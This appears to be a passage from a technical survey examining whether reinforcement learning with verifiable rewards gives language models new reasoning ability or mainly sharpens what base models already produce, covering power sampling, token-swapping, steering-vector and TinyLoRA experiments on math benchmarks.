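For the two Qwen models on MATH-500, power sampling recovers 86 to 87 percent of GRPO's gain over sampling at temperature 1. Temperature 1 is a weak baseline, since lowering it to 1/4, which is much closer to greedy decoding, recovers more than half of the gain. Power sampling recovers 61 percent of the remaining gain for one model and 70 percent for the other.

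The HumanEval results show that power sampling improves programming more than training on mathematics does, but not that it would beat a model trained on programming. Its large lead with Phi-3.5-mini is mostly due to a poor training run, since GRPO barely helped that model on MATH-500 and made it worse at programming.

Power sampling also kept the base model's variety. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than the GRPO model's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

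Most of the rewriting is unnecessary. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) skip any block in which the model is nearly certain of every token. In the other blocks, they start rewrites just before the tokens the model is least certain about. They reached 75.8 percent on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and their method ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original across their benchmarks. The benefit therefore seems to come from a small number of uncertain choices.

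### Whether the power distribution is the right target

Ten rewrites per block may be far too few to reach the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. At high α, it acted much like a simple hill-climber, accepting rewrites almost entirely on whether they raised the probability and then getting stuck near one likely trace. They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a later method that writes many texts in parallel and repeatedly copies the favoured ones. In a run with 64 texts, the final texts had only six distinct beginnings.

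If these samplers just pick likely traces, cruder methods should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried two such methods. The first draws several complete traces at temperature 1/4 and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The second generates 16 traces in parallel and, every 64 tokens, replaces them with copies of the four most probable.

They also tried to get closer to the power distribution itself by fine-tuning a model to imitate it. The fine-tuning used reinforcement learning with the base model's own log-probability as the reward, so it needed no verifier. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

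| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Likeliest complete trace | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Copying the likeliest every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning toward the power distribution | Collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

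Copying the most likely traces came within a point of Power-SMC on all three models. The closer approximation did best on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also raised that model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 35.9 to 41.0 percent, a gain of only about ten questions. It did worse than both Power-SMC and the copying method on Phi-3.5-mini.

On the Qwen base model, fine-tuning toward the power distribution made the outputs far too short. Every extra token multiplies a trace's probability by a number below 1. A five-token reply with probability 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.03, while a 600-token solution at 0.95 per token has about 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Raising both to the fourth power makes the gap much wider. Talwar and colleagues argue that the existing samplers avoid this problem only because they never get close to their target distribution.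 Instruction tuning gives a model stronger tendencies about answer length, which may be why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't collapse to short outputs.

They also found that fine-tuning with a mild α of 1.5 raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@k at large k. The reward contained no information about correctness, so a modest rise in pass@k after training is not enough to show that a model learned from the verifier.

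### When wrong answers are the likelier ones

All these methods rely on correct traces being more probable than incorrect ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out exactly how much depends on this. Let P be the chance that a trace drawn from the power distribution is correct. The odds of success are the sum of p(y)<sup>α</sup> over correct traces divided by the same sum over incorrect ones. The logarithm of those odds changes with α at a rate equal to

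δ = (average log p of correct traces) − (average log p of incorrect traces)

where both averages are taken under the power distribution at the current α. It follows that

dP/dα = P(1 − P) δ

More sharpening therefore helps when correct traces are more likely on average than incorrect ones, and hurts when they aren't. If all six of A's completions in the earlier example are correct and B's is wrong, power sampling with α = 4 cuts accuracy from 60 percent to 2 percent.

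Sharpening can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it, because δ changes with α. Suppose a model has five correct traces with probability 0.12 each, one wrong trace with probability 0.2, and 200 other wrong traces with probability 0.001 each. Accuracy is 60 percent at α = 1 and rises to 68 percent at α = 1.5, as the rare wrong traces lose most of their probability. It falls to 39 percent by α = 4, because sharpening favors the most probable trace, which is wrong.

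The best α also varies across real problems. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α, from 1 to 16, on 20 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One problem needed α = 16 for its best accuracy, another reached perfect accuracy at α = 2, and others peaked in between. Average accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with α = 4 throughout than with the best value for each problem. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the best values were picked after seeing the results and some of the differences will be noise.

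Their own method adjusts α separately for each problem. It has no access to the correct answers, so it uses agreement between samples as a substitute, and raises α when the more common answers also have the more likely traces. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 81.4 percent on MATH-500 this way, above the GRPO model's 78.5 percent. However, the method takes a majority vote over its samples, while the GRPO model had one attempt. With Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, the method scored slightly below GRPO on MATH-500 even with the vote.

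Agreement can also mislead, as it would have in the glasses problem. A model that makes the same mistake most of the time will look confident and consistent.

### Are trained models sharpened base models?

A decoding method can match a trained model's score without producing the same distribution, so some researchers have compared the distributions directly. Chess is convenient for this comparison because each position has a short list of legal moves. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human games and then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then used GRPO to train these fine-tuned models, which are the base models in their comparison, on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

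They estimated each model's probability for every legal move by averaging over 128 reasoning traces per position. They then looked for the α that best turned the base model's move probabilities into the trained model's. For a 50-million-parameter model, the best single α rose from 1.05 after 50 training steps to 1.35 after 750, so training sharpened the model on average. But a single α explained only 17 percent of the change in the move probabilities. When each position had its own α, the median α was 1.72 and the median share explained was 49 percent. Some of the unexplained change may be noise from estimating the probabilities with 128 traces.

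On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the base model already favoured. On harder ones, it more often brought a correct move with a probability below 5 percent into the top three, but also more often strengthened a wrong move that the base model already favoured. Raising all the move probabilities in a position to the same power never changes their order, so it could not have raised the rank of those rare correct moves. Sampling may still have found them, since a move with a probability of 1 percent has a 72 percent chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples.

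In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) ran similar tests on mathematics. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on MATH for 100 steps with a reward for correct answers, using a prompt format that suppresses the model's usual long reasoning. On 512 held-out problems, sampled accuracy rose from 42.8 to 75.3 percent and greedy accuracy from 51.2 to 73.3 percent.

A lower temperature can't explain the greedy gain, because it never changes which token is most probable. To test whether it explains the sampled gain, Lin and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its next-token choices were at least as uncertain as the base model's. The trained model kept 32.2 points of its 32.5-point gain.

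On 121 problems, the base model's most common answer was wrong, but at least one of 32 samples was right. After training, that wrong answer's share of the samples fell from 28 to 11 percent, and accuracy on these problems rose by 49.9 points. If training had sharpened the distribution of answers, the wrong answer would have become more common.

They trained another copy with the same settings but rewarded it for giving the base model's most common answer, whether or not it was correct. That answer was right on 62.7 percent of the problems. After 100 steps, reinforcing the model's existing preferences in this way had raised sampled accuracy on the held-out problems by 16.9 points, about half as much as the correctness reward had. Pass@32 had dropped 4.9 points below the base model's. On problems that the base model had failed in all 32 samples, the share of samples giving its most common wrong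 answer rose from 22 to 36 percent, while the correctness reward lowered it to 13 percent.

These figures come from one training run of a small model, and the prompt format inflates the gain from training. On 250 of the harder MATH problems, the base model scored 25.8 percent and the trained model 62.9 percent in a format that suppresses long reasoning. With the normal thinking format and a longer token limit, the base model scored 61.4 percent and the trained model 68.6 percent, so the trained model's lead fell from about 37 points to about 7. Much of the 37-point gain came from restoring long reasoning that the prompt had switched off, and longer reasoning alone can change which answer the model gives most often.

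Both sets of tests also sharpen the probabilities of moves or answers, while power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole traces. Sharpening whole traces can change how the answers rank, as in the earlier example, where B overtakes A. The results are therefore strong evidence against a uniform sharpening of answers, but weaker evidence against the version that Karan and Du proposed.

### What success and failure of decoding imply

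When better decoding raises a base model's score, greedy decoding must have understated what that model could do. The evidence for this is strong, and in one respect stronger than pass@k, because no verifier picks out the correct trace afterwards. The computation needed to reach the extra solutions is also known, such as nine times the usual number of tokens. Even if better decoding matches the score of a trained model, that doesn't prove that training works by sharpening, since the two methods may solve different problems or solve the same ones differently.

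When decoding falls short of the trained model, the natural conclusion is that the correctness reward supplied information that the base model's probabilities did not contain. This is a weaker claim than saying the trained model carries out new computation. In the example where A's completions are correct, conditioning on success would always start with A, while power sampling would choose B 98 percent of the time. Both methods select from the same seven traces without changing what the network computes, and they differ only because conditioning on success uses the answer key.

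Rejecting the sharpening hypothesis therefore does not rule out the broader selection view. A reward that favors unlikely correct traces over likely wrong ones is still selecting, as long as the base model could produce the correct ones. To distinguish selection from new computation, we have to examine the points within traces where the base and trained models would write different tokens.

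## Which token choices carry the gain

At most points in a trace, a base model and its trained version have the same most probable next token. Zhang and colleagues call the exceptions disagreement positions. They had a base model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's choice at each disagreement position. This tested how much of the gain from training could come from those choices.

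### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the trained model was a copy that Zhang and colleagues had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. At each step, both models predicted the next token from the same text. If their most probable tokens differed, the decoder added the trained model's token to the text. If they matched, it sampled the next token from the base model at temperature 0.6.

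The test set was the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The second and third rows of the table show simpler changes to the base model's decoding.

| Source of the text | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" and using its own greedy token at disagreement positions | 14.74% | 36.67% |
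| Base model, using the trained model's token at disagreement positions | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

Borrowing about 4 percent of the tokens recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in pass@1, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 109 percent. On MATH-500, the same method recovered 86 to 107 percent of the gain for three pairs of models.

Power sampling, which favours whole traces that the base model rates as likely, did much worse. On MATH-500 it recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain over sampling at temperature 0.6. On the 120 AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy with power sampling works out to 10.9 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for ordinary sampling in the same test and 11.7 percent for greedy decoding. Power sampling also left more AIME traces without a final answer, 22.4 percent compared with 12.2 percent. A longer run of the sampler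 might do better, but with these settings the base model's probabilities were a poor substitute for the trained model's choices.

### Why near-complete recovery is partly built in

If the decoder takes the base model's most probable token at the agreement positions instead of sampling, it also takes the trained model's most probable token, so the output matches the trained model's greedy path word for word. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran essentially this test in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They report that changing 1 to 4 percent of the base model's tokens reproduces the trained model's accuracy exactly, but the test's design made that result almost certain.

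The version by Zhang and colleagues is more informative because the base model samples at the agreement positions, where a bad sample could have spoiled the solution. This mostly didn't happen. The base model could continue from the trained model's choices, which is evidence that its computation at most tokens was already good enough.

Although only four percent of the tokens come from the trained model, they make the text very different from what the base model would have written alone. A trace contains about 250 of these tokens, and each becomes part of the text that the base model continues. Average trace length rose from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

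### The opening word

All 1,920 mixed traces began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", with no other help, recovered 35 percent of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so its effect must come from the kind of text that tends to follow it.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Sophie Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar effect to the training data. In Olmo-3-7B's training data, "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces. Starting the model's response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its MATH-500 score from 42 to 78 percent, above the trained version's 75 percent. The researchers then retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint on data in which "chicken" replaced "okay". Starting this model's response with "Chicken" gave 37.2 percent, compared with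 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited data.

Longer traces don't fully explain the benefit of "Okay". Some other openings made Olmo's responses about twice as long as "Okay" did, but scored below the base model with no forced opening. "Okay" also did better than no forced opening at equal token limits of 1,000 or more.

These openings are a clear example of a solution that the base model can reach by sampling but not by greedy decoding. In Qwen3-14B, training raised the probability of opening with "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58. Greedy decoding would not choose an opening with a probability of 0.04, but 100 samples from the base model would have a 98 percent chance of including it.

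Sophie Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B matched its trained version on four mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024, when given the right opening, whereas Zhang and colleagues recovered only about a third of the gain. The two studies used different models, token limits and training. Wang and colleagues trained on MATH, while Zhang and colleagues used a harder set of competition problems, which may have taught their model more than how to begin. Their base model also had an unusual tendency to continue the chat format instead of starting a solution. In 43 percent of the mixed traces, "Alright" replaced the "Assistant" that the base model would have written, and some of the benefit may come from preventing this error.

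### Choices after the opening

The later replacements added 5.2 percentage points beyond the gain from "Alright", more than half of the total gain. Most of this later benefit depends on the trained model's particular choices. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's own greedy token at the disagreement positions, which also keeps it from sampling a poor token where it is uncertain, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points.

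Two rules that made the base model write "Wait" more often lowered its accuracy, even though the trained model writes the word about 5.7 times per trace and the base model 0.3 times. The first rule forced the word when the base model began a new section after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10 to 4.5 percent. The second inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.25 percent. All 282 traces with six or more insertions under the second rule were wrong. Both rules often interrupted reasoning that was going well, so a rule with better timing might still help.

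In one mixed trace for a 2025 AIME problem, a well-timed token led to a corrected answer. The problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions form two families. The model counted 67 pairs in one family and 51 in the other, and added them to get 118. At that point, the base model's greedy token would have started a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait", and the trace continued with a question about whether the families overlap. The base model wrote most of the check that followed, found that (0, 0) was in both families, and corrected the total to 117.

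The base model alone failed this problem in all 16 attempts, although two of them ended with 118. It could do the algebra and could check for an overlap when something prompted it to, but it did not start the check on its own. The trained model solved the problem in 15 of 16 attempts.

A well-timed "Wait" doesn't always lead to a correct answer, though. In the AIME problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, a mixed trace relied on the assumption that the diagonals lay along the axes. The trained model's "Wait" was followed by justified doubt about this assumption, but the solution still used it and ended with the wrong answer.

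Opening and pausing words such as "Wait" also made up only a small part of the changes. Zhang and colleagues classified the replacements in 38 successful traces for problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary words, such as "perhaps" to "maybe", and only 2.6 percent involved opening words, pauses or the prefix "Re". Many of the wording changes may have been irrelevant, but the experiment doesn't show which ones.

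### Swapping tokens in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also put the base model's tokens into the trained model's traces, using Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it, SimpleRL and the stronger DAPO. It compared the base and trained models' next-token distributions, rather than their greedy tokens, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most log 2, or about 0.69.

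The decoder sampled the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table shows roughly how many tokens per trace it had to change on AIME 2024 to bring one model to the other's level.

| Model writing most of the text | Model supplying the swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Above 25% |
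| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

Part of this result also follows from a mathematical bound. Meng and colleagues prove that if the decoder swaps tokens wherever the KL divergence exceeds ε, the KL divergence between the mixed traces and those of the model supplying the tokens is at most ε times the average number of unswapped positions. A low enough threshold therefore makes the mixture behave almost exactly like that model. Only the experiment shows how few swaps this takes.

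Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, so the gain does not seem to depend on one decisive token per trace. The base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable in context, even when they ruined the solution. A token such as "Alright" can evidently matter because of the text that tends to follow it, even if a reader would see little difference between it and the alternatives.

Changes this sparse are common after RLVR. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) covers ten combinations of base model, trained model and dataset, and reports a divergence above 0.1 at 0.1 to 7.7 percent of positions. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on example solutions instead, the changes were much more widespread.

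### How improbable the new choices were

Most of the tokens that training promotes were not very unlikely under the base model. In the theory of rare steps, a model fails because it almost never takes some step that the solution needs. If training works by teaching such steps, we might expect it to promote very unlikely tokens instead.

At each position where the trained and base models disagreed, Akgül and colleagues ranked the trained model's preferred token among the base model's options. Across four pairs of models, the average rank was between 2.1 and 2.4. A disagreement rules out rank 1, so the trained model nearly always chose the base model's second choice. Their figures show that it chose a token outside the base model's top five at about 1 to 3 percent of these positions, although they write that it never did.

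A token can rank second and still be very improbable if the base model is nearly certain of its first choice, so Meng and colleagues also looked at probabilities. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the base model assigned a probability below 0.01 to only about 5 percent of DAPO's top choices and close to none of SimpleRL's.

Sampling can easily find one token with a probability of 0.01, but finding several in the same trace is much harder. If 5 percent of the 280 tokens that DAPO supplied were this improbable, a typical trace would contain 14 of them. If a solution needed all 14 exactly as written, the base model would produce them less than once in 10<sup>28</sup> attempts.

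SimpleRL roughly tripled the base model's accuracy while promoting almost none of those improbable tokens, so a large gain is possible with very few of them. DAPO promoted more of them and gained more, and Meng and colleagues suggest that these rare promotions may be important. However, the two versions were also trained differently, and none of these experiments tested the improbable choices directly by undoing only those choices in DAPO's traces.

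### Where training needs to act

Training experiments give a partial answer. Shenzhi Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked at positions where the model is uncertain, as measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The choice between "Add" and "Pair", with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, has an entropy of 0.673, so it would just make the top fifth. Words such as "since", "suppose" and "however" are common at these positions.

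They then ran RLVR with updates only on the fifth of tokens where the model was most uncertain. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 70.7 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 66.6 percent when updating on every token. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 54.2 percent, compared with 53.7 percent. Updating only on the other four fifths worked much worse. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87 percent of the most uncertain positions were the same before and after training.

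This suggests that training works mainly where the base model already gives several tokens substantial probability. But all positions share the same weights, so updates from uncertain positions can also change the model's choices elsewhere. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions.

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, argue that entropy and divergence miss the direction of a change. They measure it for each token as

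Δ log p = log p<sub>trained</sub> − log p<sub>base</sub>

A negative Δ log p means that training made the token less likely. In the test, the base model samples a token, and the decoder replaces it if Δ log p is far enough below zero. Replacing about 10 percent of tokens this way matched the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024. Choosing positions by divergence required more replacements, and choosing them by entropy required more still. Entropy therefore helps locate where the models differ, but it cannot show whether training made the sampled token less likely.

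They also found that improbable tokens matter during training. For a token with probability p, the size of the update to the scores before softmax is proportional to 1 − p. With the same reward, a token with probability 0.01 gets an update 99 times as large as one with probability 0.99. Rare steps still become more likely only slowly under the softmax rule, because an improbable token gets this large update only when the model samples it.

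To test whether these tokens are needed, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with top-p truncation, which stops the model from sampling the least likely ones. Even a mild setting of 0.95 reduced final accuracy substantially, and stricter settings reduced it further. In a separate experiment, they gave improbable tokens more weight in the updates. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 42.1 to 43.8 percent, and pass@16 from 57.9 to 62.3 percent.

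This is good evidence that RLVR benefits from trying unlikely tokens, but weaker evidence that the finished solutions depend on them. At a position where one token has a probability of 0.96, truncation at 0.95 removes every alternative, so training cannot reinforce any that would work better. The harm could come from this general loss of exploration rather than from the loss of a few essential tokens.

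### One exact trace and all correct traces

If each of a trace's 250 borrowed tokens has a probability of 0.3 under the base model, the chance that it writes all of them is about 10<sup>−131</sup>. Any exact wording of a long text is improbable, though, and reachability depends on the total probability of all the correct traces. The base model gets 10 percent of its AIME attempts right without help, so it does not need the trained model's wording on the problems it solves.

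In the problem about pairs of numbers, the essential step was to check for an overlap, and "Wait" was only one way to begin that check. The base model could also have written "But (0, 0) appears twice", or checked for the overlap before adding the totals. Its 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17 percent. Two attempts had already reached 118, so the correct answer might well have appeared in a few hundred more attempts.

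Looking at single tokens can also make a step seem easier than it is. Suppose a key idea takes six tokens, and each is the base model's second choice with a probability of 0.2. No single token looks unusual, but the base model writes the whole phrase only once in 15,625 tries on average. If no other wording or route leads to the solution, the step is hard for the base model.

The measurements are therefore evidence against the idea that most of the gain comes from individually very improbable tokens. It is still unknown whether training makes rare ideas more common, because nobody has added up the base model's probability over all the ways of expressing each idea.

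### More problems solved in 256 attempts

With 256 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 61.6 percent, the trained model 61.4 percent, and the base model with borrowed tokens 67.5 percent. Borrowing tokens gave the base model a lead of 6.1 percentage points over the trained model, with a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model alone was about the same size but less certain, because the interval of −0.3 to 10.7 includes zero. The pattern was similar at 8 billion parameters, where the base model solved 68.3 percent, the trained model 66.8 percent, and the base model with borrowed tokens 72.5 percent.

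To check whether using both models would have the same effect without combining them within a solution, Zhang and colleagues had one model write each entire solution, choosing the trained model with probability 0.92 and the base model otherwise. This matched the borrowing method's pass@1 but solved only 61.45 percent of problems in 256 attempts, so the benefit came from combining the models within a solution. All these comparisons use equal numbers of attempts, but borrowing uses more computation per attempt because both models run at every token.

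Lucky guesses could account for some of the lead, since the grading covered only final answers. In 16 attempts at each problem, the borrowing method averaged 8.8 different answers and the trained model 8.0. But the base model averaged 9.4 and still solved fewer problems, so variety alone doesn't explain the lead.

The 67.5 percent does not measure what the base model can reach on its own, because the trained model supplied about 250 tokens per trace. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish that training creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model. But the results weaken one argument for the selection view. A trained model that solves no more problems than its base model in 256 attempts may still have learned token choices that help the base model solve more.

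### Borrowed tokens can carry borrowed ability

A model that needs help with only 4 percent of its tokens does not necessarily already have the ability. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Changshuo Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a base model with 0.6 billion parameters, letting an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model write single tokens where the two disagreed strongly. When the larger model wrote about 4 percent of the tokens, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0 to 29.1 percent. When it wrote about 13 percent, accuracy rose to 52.4 percent, above the 43.4 percent of the small model's own reasoning version.

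The small model generated most of the tokens, but the larger model processed all the preceding text each time it supplied one and could use abilities that the small model lacked. Taking 25 percent of tokens from the larger model at random positions scored only 26.4 percent, so the choice of positions mattered a great deal. Evidently, a few tokens from a larger model can add a lot of ability if they are placed well.

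The same could be true when the help comes from a trained version of the same model. In the 38 successful traces that Zhang and colleagues examined, about five replacements per trace changed a number. In one geometry problem, the base model's greedy token gave a side length of 0, and the trained model's token gave 6, which led to the right position for a corner. The replacement would look the same whether the base model had also computed the 6 but ranked it second, or only the trained model could compute the length from that text. In the first case, training would only have changed the ranking.

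## What training changes inside the network

Token choices can't show whether the base model had already computed the side length of 6 in the geometry problem, so some researchers study the network's weights and its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each token. If training adds no new computation, the base network should already have the operations it needs and lack only a signal to start them.

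### Giving the base model only a signal

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to supply only that signal. They first sorted the trained model's reasoning into a few kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a fixed list of patterns, called features. Many autoencoders have tens of thousands of features, but theirs had only 5 to 15, so each feature had to cover a broad kind of sentence.

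For each kind of step, they then trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the base model toward that step when added to its activations. They added it about 37 percent of the way through the layers, and a small extra network set its strength. Text generation then worked like this:

1. Both models read the same text and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, that token joins the text.
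3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the trained model's activation and picks a kind of step.
4. The matching vector steers the base model, which then chooses the token itself.

The last step is the main difference from the token-replacement experiments, where the trained model supplied the token. The table gives results for four Qwen2.5 base models and the Open-Reasoner-Zero models that other researchers trained from them by reinforcement learning.

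| Model size and benchmark | Base | Steered base | Trained | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, GSM8K | 25.0% | 43.2% | 47.0% | 83% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 51.9% | 68.1% | 74.7% | 71% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 88% |
| 32B, GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| 0.5B, MATH-500 | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
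| 32B, MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Averaged over these problems and a third set of 1,000 MATH problems, steering recovered 76 percent of the gap while acting on only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. It recovered about 11 percent for five other models that had learned from written demonstrations, four of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The clearest comparison is between two models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by distillation. The two scored within two points of each other on MATH-500, but steering recovered 60 percent of the base model's gap to the first and only 15 percent of its gap to the second. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation also changes the operations. They add that the low figure for distillation could instead reflect a weakness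 in how they trained the vectors.

Some of the recovery is built into the experiment, as it was with token replacement, because the vectors were trained to bring out the trained model's choices where the two models disagree, and the steered model decodes greedily.

But the same few vectors serve every problem, so they cannot contain the answers. A choice among 15 vectors carries less than four bits of information. If the next token should be a 6, a vector can push the base model toward calculating, but the 6 must come from the base model's own layers. The control experiments also show that both the vectors and the choice among them matter. For the 1.5B and 32B models, the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Picking the kind of step at random cut this to between 20 and 28 percent, and random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy below the base model's.

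This is good evidence that the base models already had most of the operations that GSM8K requires. The evidence is weaker for harder problems. On MATH-500, steering left the two larger models 12 to 14 points short of their trained versions. A dozen vectors may be too crude to close that gap, or the trained models may compute something that the base models don't. Some of the base models' failures also had little to do with mathematics. The 32B base model scored slightly lower than the 7B one on GSM8K, which suggests a problem with format or habit that a small intervention could fix.

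The results concern the greedy path with outside help, so they don't measure how often the base model would find these solutions by sampling. Recognising that a total needs checking is itself a computation, and in these experiments the trained network always performed it. Nobody has shown that the base network's activations contain a signal for this. If they don't, training has added a new operation after all, though a modest one that chooses among existing ones.

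### Training thirteen numbers

If a model already has the operations it needs, training should have to add very little information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little. A common way to train fewer parameters is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it. Even the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers. Their version, TinyLoRA, can go down to one:

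W′ = W + UΣ(v<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>u</sub>P<sub>u</sub>)V<sup>T</sup>

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>u</sub>, which many weight matrices can share.

Training 13 such numbers with GRPO, 26 bytes in total, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91 percent on GSM8K, and training 120 brought it to 95 percent. Fine-tuning on example solutions reached only 83 and 84 percent at the same sizes. The paper gives two scores for the model before this training, 76 percent and 88.2 percent, so the 13 numbers added either about 15 points or only about three.

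Results on a wider set of benchmarks are more informative. The table shows average scores on GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 after training on harder problems. The last column compares each gain with the gain when training could change every weight.

| Starting model | Numbers trained | Average before | Average after | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
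| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7% | 45.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3% | 50.1% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3% | 53.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 37.2% | 43.7% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 37.2% | 52.8% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100,352 | 37.2% | 55.0% | 80% |

A few hundred parameters are far too few to encode a method for solving competition problems, so most of what the model uses must already be in its weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and training only had to change its style, for example towards longer answers. They also found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The result may therefore depend a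 lot on what the starting model has already learned.

A small change to the network can still make greedy decoding carry out new computation. In the parity example, greedy decoding stopped after the first bit because the model gave stopping a probability of 0.60 and continuing 0.40. Adding 0.41 to the score for continuing is enough to make continuing more probable. Greedy decoding then works through the whole list, which takes 50 steps that were not in the greedy path before.

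In TinyLoRA, 13 trained numbers can alter the weights in every layer because they multiply whole matrices. The experiment therefore limits how much information training added, but it doesn't measure how much the network's behavior changed at each token. The limit is still useful because an entirely new algorithm would have to fit into the few bytes that store these numbers, unless the pretrained weights were already close to it.

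### Why sparse weight changes say little

Reinforcement learning can change every weight, but it seems to leave most of them unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5 to 30 percent of the weights had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained directly from the base model, 86 percent of the weights were the same after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94 percent of the weights.

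The researchers also repeated one training run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 69.8 percent for the model from the first run, and the two models' weights were nearly identical. So the other weights did not need to change, although the researchers could identify them only after a full run.

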